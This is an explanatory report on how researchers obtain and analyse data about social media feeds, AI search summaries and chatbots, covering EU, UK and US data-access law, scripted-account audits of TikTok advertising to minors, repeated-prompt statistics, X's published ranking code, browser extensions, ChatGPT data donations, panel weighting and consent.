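Until August 2026, Article 40 did not cover any stand-alone chatbot. The DSA has no category for AI systems, but ChatGPT can search the web, so on 31 August the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation.

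Sources give different dates for when the new duties begin. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gives OpenAI four months, "until the end of November", and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) has the same end date, but that is only three months after the designation. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* puts the deadline in January 2027, which is consistent with the four months it also gives.

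It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission has treated parts of a product differently before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. But the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting ordinary chat as a related system. Even if that argument fails, they think researchers could examine how OpenAI trains the model and how it picks sources, because both shape the search answers.

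If a user asks ChatGPT about magnesium and it searches the web, the exchange falls within the designation. OpenAI could argue that the exchange falls outside it if ChatGPT answers from its training instead, although the user may not notice any difference. This distinction matters even more for research on loneliness or emotional dependence, because conversations about someone's day rarely need a web search.

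The right to public data will probably help less with chatbots than with social media, because a feed consists largely of posts that anyone can read, while chatbot conversations are private. Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT tells real people will need either internal data, with the safeguards that such intimate records require, or users who share their own transcripts.

### Britain and the United States

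The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a system of researcher access for studying online safety, but it has not yet done so. In September 2026, an expert taskforce published its advice on how to use that power. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises its three proposals: clearer guidance on scraping for public-interest research, a standard process for people to donate their own data, and a new independent body, created by law, to act as an intermediary between researchers and platforms.

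The independent body is the most ambitious of these routes. It could accredit researchers and manage their secure access to data, which might spare university teams from proving their security arrangements from scratch, as Goanta and Iamnitchi had to. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says the body will take time to set up because the government still has to settle its funding, governance and relationship with platforms. She wants work on the other routes to start now.

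British regulators have trouble getting data too. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X challenged the regulator Ofcom's demands for information under the Online Safety Act. X called the demands "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researcher access, but Congress has not passed it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has proposed several complementary ways to open up the most influential public data on platforms. Meanwhile, American researchers can apply for data under the EU law. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that applicants can live anywhere, as long as their research concerns risks in the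 EU.

### When testing breaks the terms of service

Researchers who cannot get data from a company can collect it themselves, and for some questions they have to. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps in the official tools only because they had an independent record to compare them with. But platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake profiles and automated collection, and a chatbot's terms may restrict automated prompts or attempts to bypass its safeguards. A company can sue someone who breaks its terms or, more often, close their account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political ads from volunteers, saying the project broke its rules on scraping.

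The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from legal action if they work in good faith and take care with people's data. The British taskforce suggests regulatory guidance first and a safe harbour in law later. Bekavac and Palmieri say that X's promise to stop forbidding scraping by contract does not amount to permission, and that its value will depend on whether X blocks researchers' programs technically.

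Chatbots raise the same problem, because a tester who loses her account can no longer repeat her prompts. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to commit to not suing people or suspending their accounts for testing products in good faith. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. A company that makes the decision itself can exclude its critics, as X did, but letting anyone claim the protection would extend it to firms that harvest personal data for profit. Vetting by an independent body would avoid both problems, though it would bring back some of the delay that drives researchers to scraping.

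### Privacy and security objections

Companies object that researchers may leak or misuse personal data. TikTok has argued that loosening its data safeguards for researchers could conflict with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and has asked regulators to explain how to comply with both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Bruns reports that platforms have also claimed researchers would handle sensitive data negligently.

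The objection has a basis in fact. The data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained records of tens of millions of Facebook users, came through an app that an academic had built. But the objection is much weaker for public data than for internal data. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X cannot call data too sensitive for vetted researchers while selling equivalent access to any paying customer. For internal data, the DSA already requires security measures, GDPR compliance and a check that researchers need the data they request. Those requirements are part of why the request for TikTok data failed, which is some evidence that regulators take them seriously.

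Google has raised similar concerns about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’* (Crofts, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google said the Commission's plans for this included "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". The Commission adopted its final decision in July, and chatbots that offer search can also receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google's competitors now have a settled right to data about searches and clicks, while AlgorithmWatch, which asked about clicks to study media pluralism, had no answer by September.

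### Which products the rules reach

All these rights apply to particular services, not to whole companies. Instagram is a very large platform, but Meta's smart glasses are not. Microsoft's search engine Bing is on the Commission's list, but Word is not, because a word processor is neither a platform that spreads content to the public nor a search engine. Article 40 covers two of the five products the woman used before she bought magnesium tablets, the social media app and the search engine, and it will cover at least part of the chatbot if she used ChatGPT. It does not cover the mail program that finished her sentence or the glasses that compared the labels.

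| Product family | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) | Users' own records | Testing without the company's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and video feeds | Yes, for very large services, with big gaps | Yes in law, but no approvals by September 2026 | Available on request, though what the feed showed may be missing | Possible, but often against the terms |
| Search engines with AI summaries | Yes, for Google and Bing | As for feeds; AlgorithmWatch had no data by September 2026 | Search history, not necessarily the summaries | Possible, but often against the terms |
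| ChatGPT | From January 2027, but conversations are private | From January 2027; ordinary chat is in dispute | Usually full transcripts | Repeated prompts, at the risk of losing the account |
| Other chatbots | No, unless part of a very large service | No, unless part of a very large service | Usually full transcripts | As for ChatGPT |
| Office software with AI features | No | No | The finished text, seldom the suggestions | Fairly easy on the auditor's own copy |
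| Headsets and smart glasses | No | No | Little, and often without the visual context | Staged scenes, on devices the auditor buys |

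## Testing systems with scripted accounts, repeated prompts and published code

While they wait for internal data, outsiders can test a product by using it. They run scripted accounts on feeds and send the same prompt many times to chatbots and AI search engines. Researchers can also read much of the code behind X's feed, which the company has published. These three methods provide some information about what users are exposed to, but they don't measure how it affects them.

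### Running accounts that differ in one trait

Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app shows more supplement ads to women than to men. She would proceed as follows:

1. Write two user profiles that differ only in gender.
2. Fix everything else. Both accounts use the same browser, the same location and the same rule for what to watch, like and skip.
3. Give each account a history. A program searches for a topic and watches matching videos until the app has something to base its recommendations on.
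4. Run both accounts at the same hours, so that a news event or a software update reaches both.
5. Log every item the app serves, including those the program skips.
6. Compare the logs.

If the woman's account gets 60 supplement ads and the man's gets 45, the difference may not be due to gender. Even identical accounts receive different items, because feeds contain some randomness. The auditor therefore needs a second account with the same profile. If the two female accounts get 60 and 58 ads, the gap of 15 between the woman's and man's accounts looks real, but if they get 60 and 40, that gap could easily be noise. Several copies of each profile are better, since one pair gives only a rough idea of the noise. The noise can also grow on a feed, because an account that likes a chance recommendation gets more of the same.

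An audit of Google shows the value of running identical searches at the same time as a baseline. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 100 queries from two American cities and two kinds of device, and compared the sources cited in AI Overviews. They measured overlap as the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists. Two simultaneous searches from the same city and device had an overlap of only 0.66. Searches from different cities had an overlap of 0.64, so location accounted for almost none of the difference. Without the baseline, the 0.64 could have been mistaken for a large effect of location. Changing the device lowered the overlap to 0.55.

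### TikTok's advertising to minors

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* describes a test of whether TikTok complies. Researchers at a Slovak institute created four pairs of accounts in December 2025. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The date of birth given at registration was the only deliberate signal of age. All the accounts used TikTok's desktop website through German internet connections, so that EU law applied.

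On the first day, a program searched for terms such as "skincare", and a language model judged which videos matched the account's interest. The program watched those videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. It stopped after 25 matching videos or 51 candidates. Each account and its partner then scrolled their feeds for an hour a day over ten days, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest.

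Afterwards, a second model examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four categories:

- **Formal ads:** an advertiser pays TikTok, which adds a label such as "Sponsored".
- **Disclosed ads:** a brand pays a creator or promotes its own products, and whoever posts the video applies TikTok's disclosure label.
- **Undisclosed ads:** the same kind of promotion without the label.
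- **Other videos:** no commercial purpose.

Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model about the type of ad in 90.3% of cases, and the other in 88.5%. They dropped the pair of politics accounts because the feeds had drifted into AI-made satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the researchers and the model to classify. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which the model classified 1,346 as ads.

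| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Disclosed ads | Undisclosed ads | Disclosed and undisclosed ads that matched the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 651 | 21 | 8 | 140 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, adult | 1,088 | 6 | 8 | 232 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, minor | 876 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, adult | 2,341 | 301 | 10 | 223 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, minor | 868 | 7 | 5 | 39 | 41 of 44 |
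| Gaming, adult | 1,271 | 208 | 20 | 73 | 82 of 93 |

To measure tailoring, the researchers compared each account with others of the same age but different interests. Beauty ads made up 91.9% of the disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to the minor interested in beauty and 5.6% of those shown to the other two minors, a gap of 86.3 percentage points. The gaps for the three minors ranged from 83.7 to 93.2 points, compared with 10.4 to 16.4 points for adults' formal ads, which TikTok may lawfully target.

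TikTok can tailor this content to minors without breaking the ban because Article 3(r) of the DSA counts content as advertising only if a platform is paid to promote it. When a cosmetics brand pays an influencer instead, the ban doesn't cover the video. The DSA requires TikTok to give creators a way to declare commercial content, but not to find the videos they fail to declare. Other EU law prohibits hidden marketing but doesn't specifically require platforms to stop delivering it to minors based on their profiles. The researchers want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose, extend the ban accordingly and make platforms correct missing labels.

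The evidence for this gap is strong, but it does not show that TikTok singles out minors. Adults' disclosed and undisclosed ads were also heavily tailored, with gaps of 60.5 to 87.3 points. A beauty influencer's makeup promotion is also a beauty video, so a feed that favors beauty videos will show it whether or not anyone paid for it. The researchers did not report how often non-commercial videos matched each account's interest. Comparing that rate with the rate for ads would show whether the ads received any extra targeting.

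The finding that TikTok obeys the existing ban is weaker, because the three minors received only 28 formal ads. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other two. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test, but by an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The sample is too small to establish whether the ads were targeted.

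The audit also had no accounts with identical settings to compare. One adult account received 6 formal ads and another received 301, so something other than age strongly affects the count, which could be the account's interest or chance. The tailoring of influencer content appeared in all six accounts and is very unlikely to be noise. But minors received fewer formal ads than adults in only two of the three pairs, and identical accounts would have helped to show how meaningful that result is.

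### When a platform notices the test

Platforms look for automated accounts, largely to stop spam and fraud, and they may block an auditor's accounts too. The TikTok researchers monitored theirs continuously. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe similar precautions for 55,393 Google searches. They removed the browser flag that identifies automated software and had their program type each query one character at a time, at an irregular speed. When Google presented a CAPTCHA, they queued the search again, up to 20 times, rather than try to get past it.

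*The DSA's Blind Spot* argues that Article 40(12) lets researchers break a platform's ban on fake accounts when they study systemic risks, though that paragraph does not mention fake accounts.

A platform may serve suspected bots different content, which is harder for an auditor to notice than a ban. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected an official test, and regulators took years to find out. Auditors can guard against this by comparing automated results with a real user's. Grossman and colleagues had a team member search from a signed-in browser while their automated tool ran the same 100 queries. On a measure that gives more weight to top-ranked sources, the manual and automated source lists for AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.67, the same as two automated runs had with each other. This is reassuring for Google search, but a personalised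 feed is harder to check this way because no real user has the scripted account's history.

Automated tools can also record content that no user sees. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated and included in the code of results pages but hidden from view. A program that didn't check whether they were visible would have counted them as exposure.

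### Repeating a prompt

An auditor can test a chatbot without inventing a life history for the user. Since its answers vary, her task is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If she sees it in a proportion *p* of *n* runs, the standard error of her estimate is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose an auditor runs the same prompt 100 times, and in 20 of those runs the chatbot recommends magnesium for poor sleep without mentioning possible side effects. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. To halve the standard error, she needs 400 runs in total.

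Comparing two products takes more runs than measuring one. If one chatbot omits the side effects in 20 of 100 runs and a rival omits them in 30 of 100, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and is not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, an auditor needs about 290 runs of each product.

The formula fails when a behaviour never appears, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in a hundred runs, so a hundred clean runs do not prove that a chatbot is safe. An auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once.

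Running one prompt a hundred times also measures only how the system responds to that prompt. When Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the similarity of AI Overviews' ranked sources was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for exact repeats. Auditors should therefore vary the wording of prompts as well as repeat them. They should vary the subject too, because *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that answers drawn from small communities were much less reproducible than those from large ones.

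Answers can also differ because the web pages behind them have changed. To reduce this possibility, Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries about running gear to three AI search tools every ten minutes for about four hours. Even then, the share of Gemini's citations that went to its most-cited website varied between 5.3% and 7.7%. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) similarly reports that when prompts were repeated within a day, the average overlap in sources was between 0.32 and 0.43. This was about the same as the overlap between days, which suggests that most of the variation was random.

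Companies can also change the model behind a product without telling anyone. The two versions of GPT-4o in Hackenburg's persuasion study had the same name but were not equally persuasive. An auditor who tests one chatbot in March and another in April may mistake an update for a difference between companies, so she should alternate between the chatbots. She can also rerun a fixed set of prompts every day and look for jumps in the results larger than the standard error would explain, although 100 runs a day will reveal only large changes. A company's programming interface may let her choose a dated version of the model, but the app people use may run a different one.

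### What the 33% figure measured

Hu and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy and compared the AI Overviews with the featured snippets, which are passages that Google extracts from web pages. Both appeared on 322 of the results pages, and on about a third of those they gave inconsistent information. Most of the conflicts concerned numbers, such as how long something lasts, and only 1.8% of the pairs were direct opposites. Sielinski misreports the finding as a 33% inconsistency rate in whether AI Overviews appear when someone repeats a query.

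Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on different days. In 95.92% of the pairs, an Overview appeared either both times or neither time. Only 13.7% of all the searches produced an Overview, so most of this agreement probably came from pairs with no Overview at all, and the figure makes Overviews look more consistent than they are. If the repeated queries produced Overviews at that same rate, about a quarter of the pairs with at least one Overview had it on only one of the two days.

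When both searches returned an Overview, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases, and the average overlap in cited pages was 0.157. Some of this variation may reflect changes in the news between searches rather than randomness, since the queries were trending topics.

### Reading X's code

Published code might explain why a feed behaves as it does. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the recommendation code that X released in September 2025. The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They ignored code that the current feed never reaches, because otherwise they would have mistaken 36 leftover references from 2023 for gaps in the live system.

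They graded each component by how much an outsider can inspect. For some components, X published both the logic and the numbers, such as a rule that drops posts older than 48 hours from the main ranking. For others, it published the logic without the settings it actually uses, or only the request to an outside system, or just a name. They found 13 dead ends, where live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The most important ones affect four parts of the feed:

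| Part of the feed | What the code reveals | What is missing | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and X adds them up using weights | The model, and the real values of 30 weights that the release sets to zero | Which behaviour does X reward? |
| Paid verification | The author's blue checkmark is an input to the ranking model | How the model uses it | Do paying users get more reach? |
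| Grok's labels | Grok can mark posts as spam, violent or low quality, and filters can remove some of them | Grok's instructions and the definitions of the labels | What makes a post "spam"? |
| "Evergreen" content | Selected posts and videos can get extra routes into feeds, which are off by default | How X selects them | Who decides, and by what criteria? |

The audit still found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The system no longer applies those boosts, so descriptions that cite them are out of date.

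Grok can also label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can log how many posts of each kind it shows a particular user. This logging is switched off in the release, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has switched it on or what X does with any logs.

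These findings concern published code, and nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs it. In 2023 Elon Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but this public repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

Their list of what they could not determine is probably most useful for requests under Article 40, because a researcher can now ask for 30 named weights instead of "the algorithm". Grok's labels would still be hard to check even if X released the model's instructions, because the model might label the same post differently the second time. Auditors would need the labels that X stored when it ranked the posts.

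### Profiles without people

The TikTok accounts were only days old, and each had a single interest, engaged with every video that matched it and scrolled for one hour at a desk. Few teenagers use TikTok like that, and the researchers acknowledge that real users have overlapping interests and longer histories. An account that engages with every beauty video may receive more beauty promotions than a girl who also watches football and skips half the makeup videos.

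More detailed profiles may not solve this. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write fictional people with schedules and browsing histories, then varied mainly one attribute at a time to see how their ads changed. Expert reviewers found the characters consistent and credible, but noticed some stereotyping and invented details. If the model stereotypes low-income users, an audit may measure how advertisers treat the stereotype. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* points out that people's online experiences differ by an unknown amount, so auditors can't know how many real users a profile represents.

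A scripted account also cannot respond as a person would. *The DSA's Blind Spot* calls the beauty ads shown to its 16-year-old profile a "documented harm pathway", citing research that links such content to poor body image. The audit itself did not measure harm, because a program has no body image or buying habits for the ads to affect. Similarly, researchers cannot learn from X's code how its feed changes political opinions, or from repeated searches whether AI Overviews stop people from clicking on links. Those questions require experiments with real users. Researchers would need a record of what a real 16-year-old sees even to learn whether her feed contains as many undisclosed ads as the scripted one.

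## Recording what real users see across their devices

Outsiders have four main ways to record what users see across their devices. They can ask people to install a browser extension, install a phone app that logs use or takes screenshots, or join a data donation, in which users obtain their own records from a company and pass them on. They can also buy data from a market research firm whose panel members have agreed to tracking.

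| Tool | What it captures | What it misses | What it asks of the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Pages as they appeared, with clicks and scrolling | Phone apps, other browsers, everything before installation | One installation and a good deal of trust |
| Data donation | Years of past records, such as a full ChatGPT history | Whatever the company leaves out of the file, often including what a feed showed | Requesting, downloading and uploading the file |
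| Phone logging | Which apps someone opened, when and for how long | What the apps showed | An app that runs all day |
| Phone screen capture | Anything on the screen, in any app | Sound, and whatever appears between two shots | Pictures of private messages and much else |
| Commercial panel | Web addresses and often app names, with times | Usually the content of pages and apps | Tracking software, in return for a reward |

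If the woman who bought magnesium tablets had joined a study that used all of these methods, the extension on her work computer would have saved the AI summary above her search results, and her chatbot history would have contained the conversation from the train. A phone log would have shown twelve minutes on a social media app at breakfast, and screen capture would also have shown the magnesium videos. None of these methods would have recorded what she saw through her smart glasses.

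### How an extension reads a page, and why it breaks

A browser turns the code of a web page into a tree of nested elements. For example, a feed contains posts, and each post contains an author, some text and a count of likes. An extension can add a script to the page that reads this tree. The script finds the posts using selectors, which are short descriptions of where to look, such as "every element labelled 'article' in the main column". It then copies what it finds and sends it to the researchers.

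It is important to record the page when the user sees it, because a researcher who opens the same address later may get a different page. Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026), in *GESIS Surf*, attribute most of the difference to paywalls, logins and personalised elements, and less to the delay.

A log of clicks also misses any AI summary that someone reads without opening a link. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension for laboratory studies that saves the summaries from Google and Bing along with the ranked results. The extension also records the text under the mouse pointer, which gives a rough clue to what the person read.

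When a site changes its layout, a selector in the extension may no longer match anything. The extension often keeps running but saves no posts, so a week of failed recording can look like a week when the participant stayed off the site. Researchers can use SearchLog's trial run to check for this before a session, but a panel that records for years needs continual checks.

Najafi, Uluturk and Varol (2026), in *Social-Annotate*, try to automate the repair. Their extension collects posts and adds survey questions beside them, and it can also alter posts for experiments. The repair works as follows:

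1. A program checks a saved copy of the page for recognisable posts.
2. A language model reads a shortened copy and proposes new selectors. If they fail on the saved page, the program returns the error to the model, which tries again.
3. The program loads the extension in a real browser, submits a test survey and checks that the saved record contains details such as the post's identifier and time.
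4. A person reviews the changes and decides whether to use them.

The repair worked on saved pages of X from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026, though it could not extract posting times from the oldest. It also worked on two Bluesky pages and on current pages from five other platforms. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model, and Najafi and colleagues did not test Instagram, where some elements appear only after a click. The results are encouraging, but they come from only a handful of pages. Even a perfect repair would not recover the data that the extension missed before someone noticed the fault.

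### Panels that record for months or years

GESIS Surf is an extension built for long-term use. More than 1,000 members of a GESIS survey panel have used it over more than two years, and researchers can link their browsing to their survey answers. It records the window and tab of each click, so a researcher could see that someone read an AI summary in one tab and then opened a pharmacy's site in another.

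The extension applies privacy rules on the participant's own computer before it sends anything. On sites such as webmail, it records the name of the site but not the page. On listed pornography sites, it also hides the name but still records scrolling and click positions. Participants can pause the recording for 15 minutes at a time.

These rules protect people's email, but they also hide the "worth a try" that the mail program suggested to the woman. The extension records everything on a site that has no rule, so a small clinic's patient portal is protected only if somebody has listed it or the participant remembers to pause recording.

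The largest comparable American project is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University. It has collected browsing data from about 10,000 people since November 2022 and has an active panel of 2,000 to 3,000, according to the observatory's *For Researchers*. Its search data include AI summaries. The first outside researchers gained access in 2025, according to the Network Science Institute's *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external researchers* (2025). Academics can now also apply to study participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026).

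In *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, Quintana Mathé reports that the Observatory spends an average of about $50 to recruit each participant and loses roughly 21% of its participants a month. If that rate held, about 59 of every 1,000 recruits would remain after a year. Losses probably slow once the least committed participants have left, but those who stay may not be typical users.

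Researchers can use commercial panels instead of recruiting participants themselves. YouGov, for example, gives members 2,000 points for joining its tracking panel and 1,000 more for a full month, according to *Exposed* (2025). *Stress Bytes* (Belal, Luong and colleagues, 2025) used a German panel whose software recorded web addresses and phone apps for seven months. Such data can show that someone spent twelve minutes on TikTok, but not which videos they saw.

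Panel members may also be atypical because they answer surveys for money. Belal and colleagues removed people who spent more than a quarter of their time online on survey sites. They also dropped the least active fifth and kept only people whose browsing they could mostly categorise. This left 359 of the 981 people with desktop data in the first month.

### A ChatGPT donation from start to finish

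An extension starts recording on the day someone installs it, whereas a donated file can go back years. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 300 users in this way:

1. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity.
2. Participants requested their data from OpenAI under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them. About half lived in the United States, where they probably had no such right, but OpenAI's export function works there too.
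3. OpenAI supplied a set of files. They contained the user's profile, every conversation with its time and the model used, ratings of answers, links to shared conversations, and uploaded or generated files.
4. Participants uploaded their conversations to the researchers' website and could add most of the other files. The researchers did not collect the profile file, which holds the name, email address and phone number.
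5. Participants answered a survey about themselves and their use of chatbots. They could earn up to $12 in total.
6. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by topic, by the role the user gave ChatGPT and by other features. The researchers chose an OpenAI model because OpenAI already had the conversations. On a sample that people had labelled by hand, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 83%, depending on the task.

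The result was 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. ChatGPT often ends an answer with suggestions. Participants followed at least one such suggestion in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards.

OpenAI's aggregate reports had not shown this change in individual users' histories. But the donated data have no comparison group, so they cannot establish how much of the rise the new model caused. Participants were also gaining experience with chatbots, and longer conversations offer more chances to follow a suggestion.

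People wrote these conversations before they heard of the study, so knowing about it cannot have changed what they typed. They could still have deleted embarrassing conversations before exporting the rest.

The entry requirements are a bigger limitation. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected full histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan without such a high threshold. The median participant had 60 conversations, so more than half would have used ChatGPT too little to qualify for the study of 300. They also warn that a ChatGPT export provides no information about people who use Gemini or an assistant inside WhatsApp.

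### Why phones are the main blind spot

A phone's operating system isolates apps from one another so that a game, for example, cannot read the user's bank balance. This also prevents a research app from reading the videos inside TikTok. On a computer, a browser extension can access the page, but phone apps offer researchers nothing similar.

One way round this is to route the phone's internet traffic through research software, but encryption hides most of the content. *Haystack* (2015) describes an app that could decrypt traffic if the participant installed a special certificate. Android apps have rejected such certificates by default since 2016. The National Internet Observatory's phone apps also route traffic through research software, and its *FAQ* has instructions for seven brands of phone that may shut down its Android app to save battery.

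Logging app use is easier. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* recorded when 10,099 adults unlocked their Android phones and how long they used different categories of app over four weeks. Researchers who cannot collect this data automatically may ask participants to submit it themselves. In *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, 11- to 18-year-olds uploaded three screenshots a day of their phone's screen-time report. Neither method records what an app displayed, so neither could show whether a real 16-year-old's feed contains as many undisclosed ads as the scripted one. The Observatory could not show this either, because it admits only adults.

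Screen capture comes closest. Stanford's Screenomics software takes a screenshot every five seconds while the phone is in use. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) reports 111 million screenshots from 145 people over a year. That is about 770,000 each, or roughly three hours of screen time a day. (The paper gives 772,709 as a daily average per person, but a day has only 17,280 five-second intervals, so this must be the total.)

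Screenshots can still miss a video that someone swipes past between captures, and they may show only a microphone icon during a spoken conversation with a chatbot. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) notes that the software also does not record taps or typing. Few people accept this much intrusion without being paid. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), 17 Android users each received $200 for one week of screenshots, questionnaires and interviews. At that rate, the two groups of 1,089 people each needed to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would cost about $436,000.

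The German panel gives a rough idea of how much use desktop recording misses. Of the 1,437 people in its first month, 456 had no desktop data, so a desktop tool would have missed 32% of them, though some may have owned a computer without the tracker. Over the whole study, 22% of recorded visits were to phone apps. A desktop tool would have missed those visits as well as visits to websites on phones, which are included in the other 78%. The 22% is a share of visits, and an hour on TikTok may count as a single visit, so the share of time could be quite different.

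### When heavy users are more likely to join

People who use a product a lot may be more willing to join a study of it. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are heavy users, who average 60 minutes a day, and the other 80% average 10 minutes. The true average is:

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 minutes

Researchers invite 10,000 users. Heavy users are twice as likely to accept, at 2% against 1%, so 40 heavy and 80 light users join. Heavy users now make up a third of the sample, and its average is:

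(40 × 60 + 80 × 10) / 120 = 26.7 minutes

This is a third too high. Inviting ten times as many people would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Weighting corrects the error by counting each person according to how over- or under-represented her group is. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each heavy user gets 0.2 / 0.333 = 0.6 and each light user gets 0.8 / 0.667 = 1.2, so the weighted average is:

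(40 × 0.6 × 60 + 80 × 1.2 × 10) / 120 = 20 minutes

The correction depends on knowing that 20% of users are heavy users, and often only the company knows this. A researcher who wrongly assumed 30% would get an estimate of 25 minutes, hardly better than with no weighting. Researchers therefore tend to weight by traits in the census, such as age and education, which helps only if those traits predict use.

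Weighting also assumes that the people who join resemble those in their group who refuse. If the light users who joined averaged 15 minutes instead of 10, the weighted result would be 24 minutes, even with the right weights. This is a serious concern for chatbot studies, because people who confide in a chatbot may be the least willing to share their transcripts. And weighting can't account for a group with no members in the sample, such as the users with fewer than 100 conversations whom Karnam and colleagues excluded.

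Large weights also make results noisier. In Quintana Mathé's figures, 17% of the Observatory's active participants had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% of American adults. Each of those participants would need a weight of about 2.2, and everyone else about 0.75. By the usual approximation, an average from 3,000 participants weighted this way is as precise as one from about 2,290 unweighted participants.

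### Consent from participants and from everyone else

Few people read consent forms closely, so the Observatory tests whether participants have understood theirs. They answer seven questions, including one on whether the study can guarantee that nobody will identify them, which it cannot. Anyone who gets fewer than five right must try again and pass before joining.

Participants who leave a study do not always have the right to have their data deleted. The Observatory keeps the data of people who withdraw, with no end date. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their data within three years of finishing the project.

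A participant can consent only for herself. The friend who received the email about magnesium never agreed to a study, and neither did the people whose posts appear in a participant's feed. Chat histories can be more revealing, because people ask chatbots about a sister's depression or a colleague's behaviour. Karnam and colleagues report information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one message and its answer). Only 22% of turns contained any personal data, so the 12.8% may be a share of those turns alone, which would still be about 21,000 turns.

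Researchers can't practically ask all these people for permission, so they must collect less about them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script to remove names and contact details on the participant's computer before upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations, describes further automatic filtering after upload that replaced names and locations with generic placeholders. Removing details before upload protects people better because researchers can't leak details they never received. A study can go further and send only totals, as Haystack did, but then nobody can recheck how the text was labeled or use it to answer a new question.

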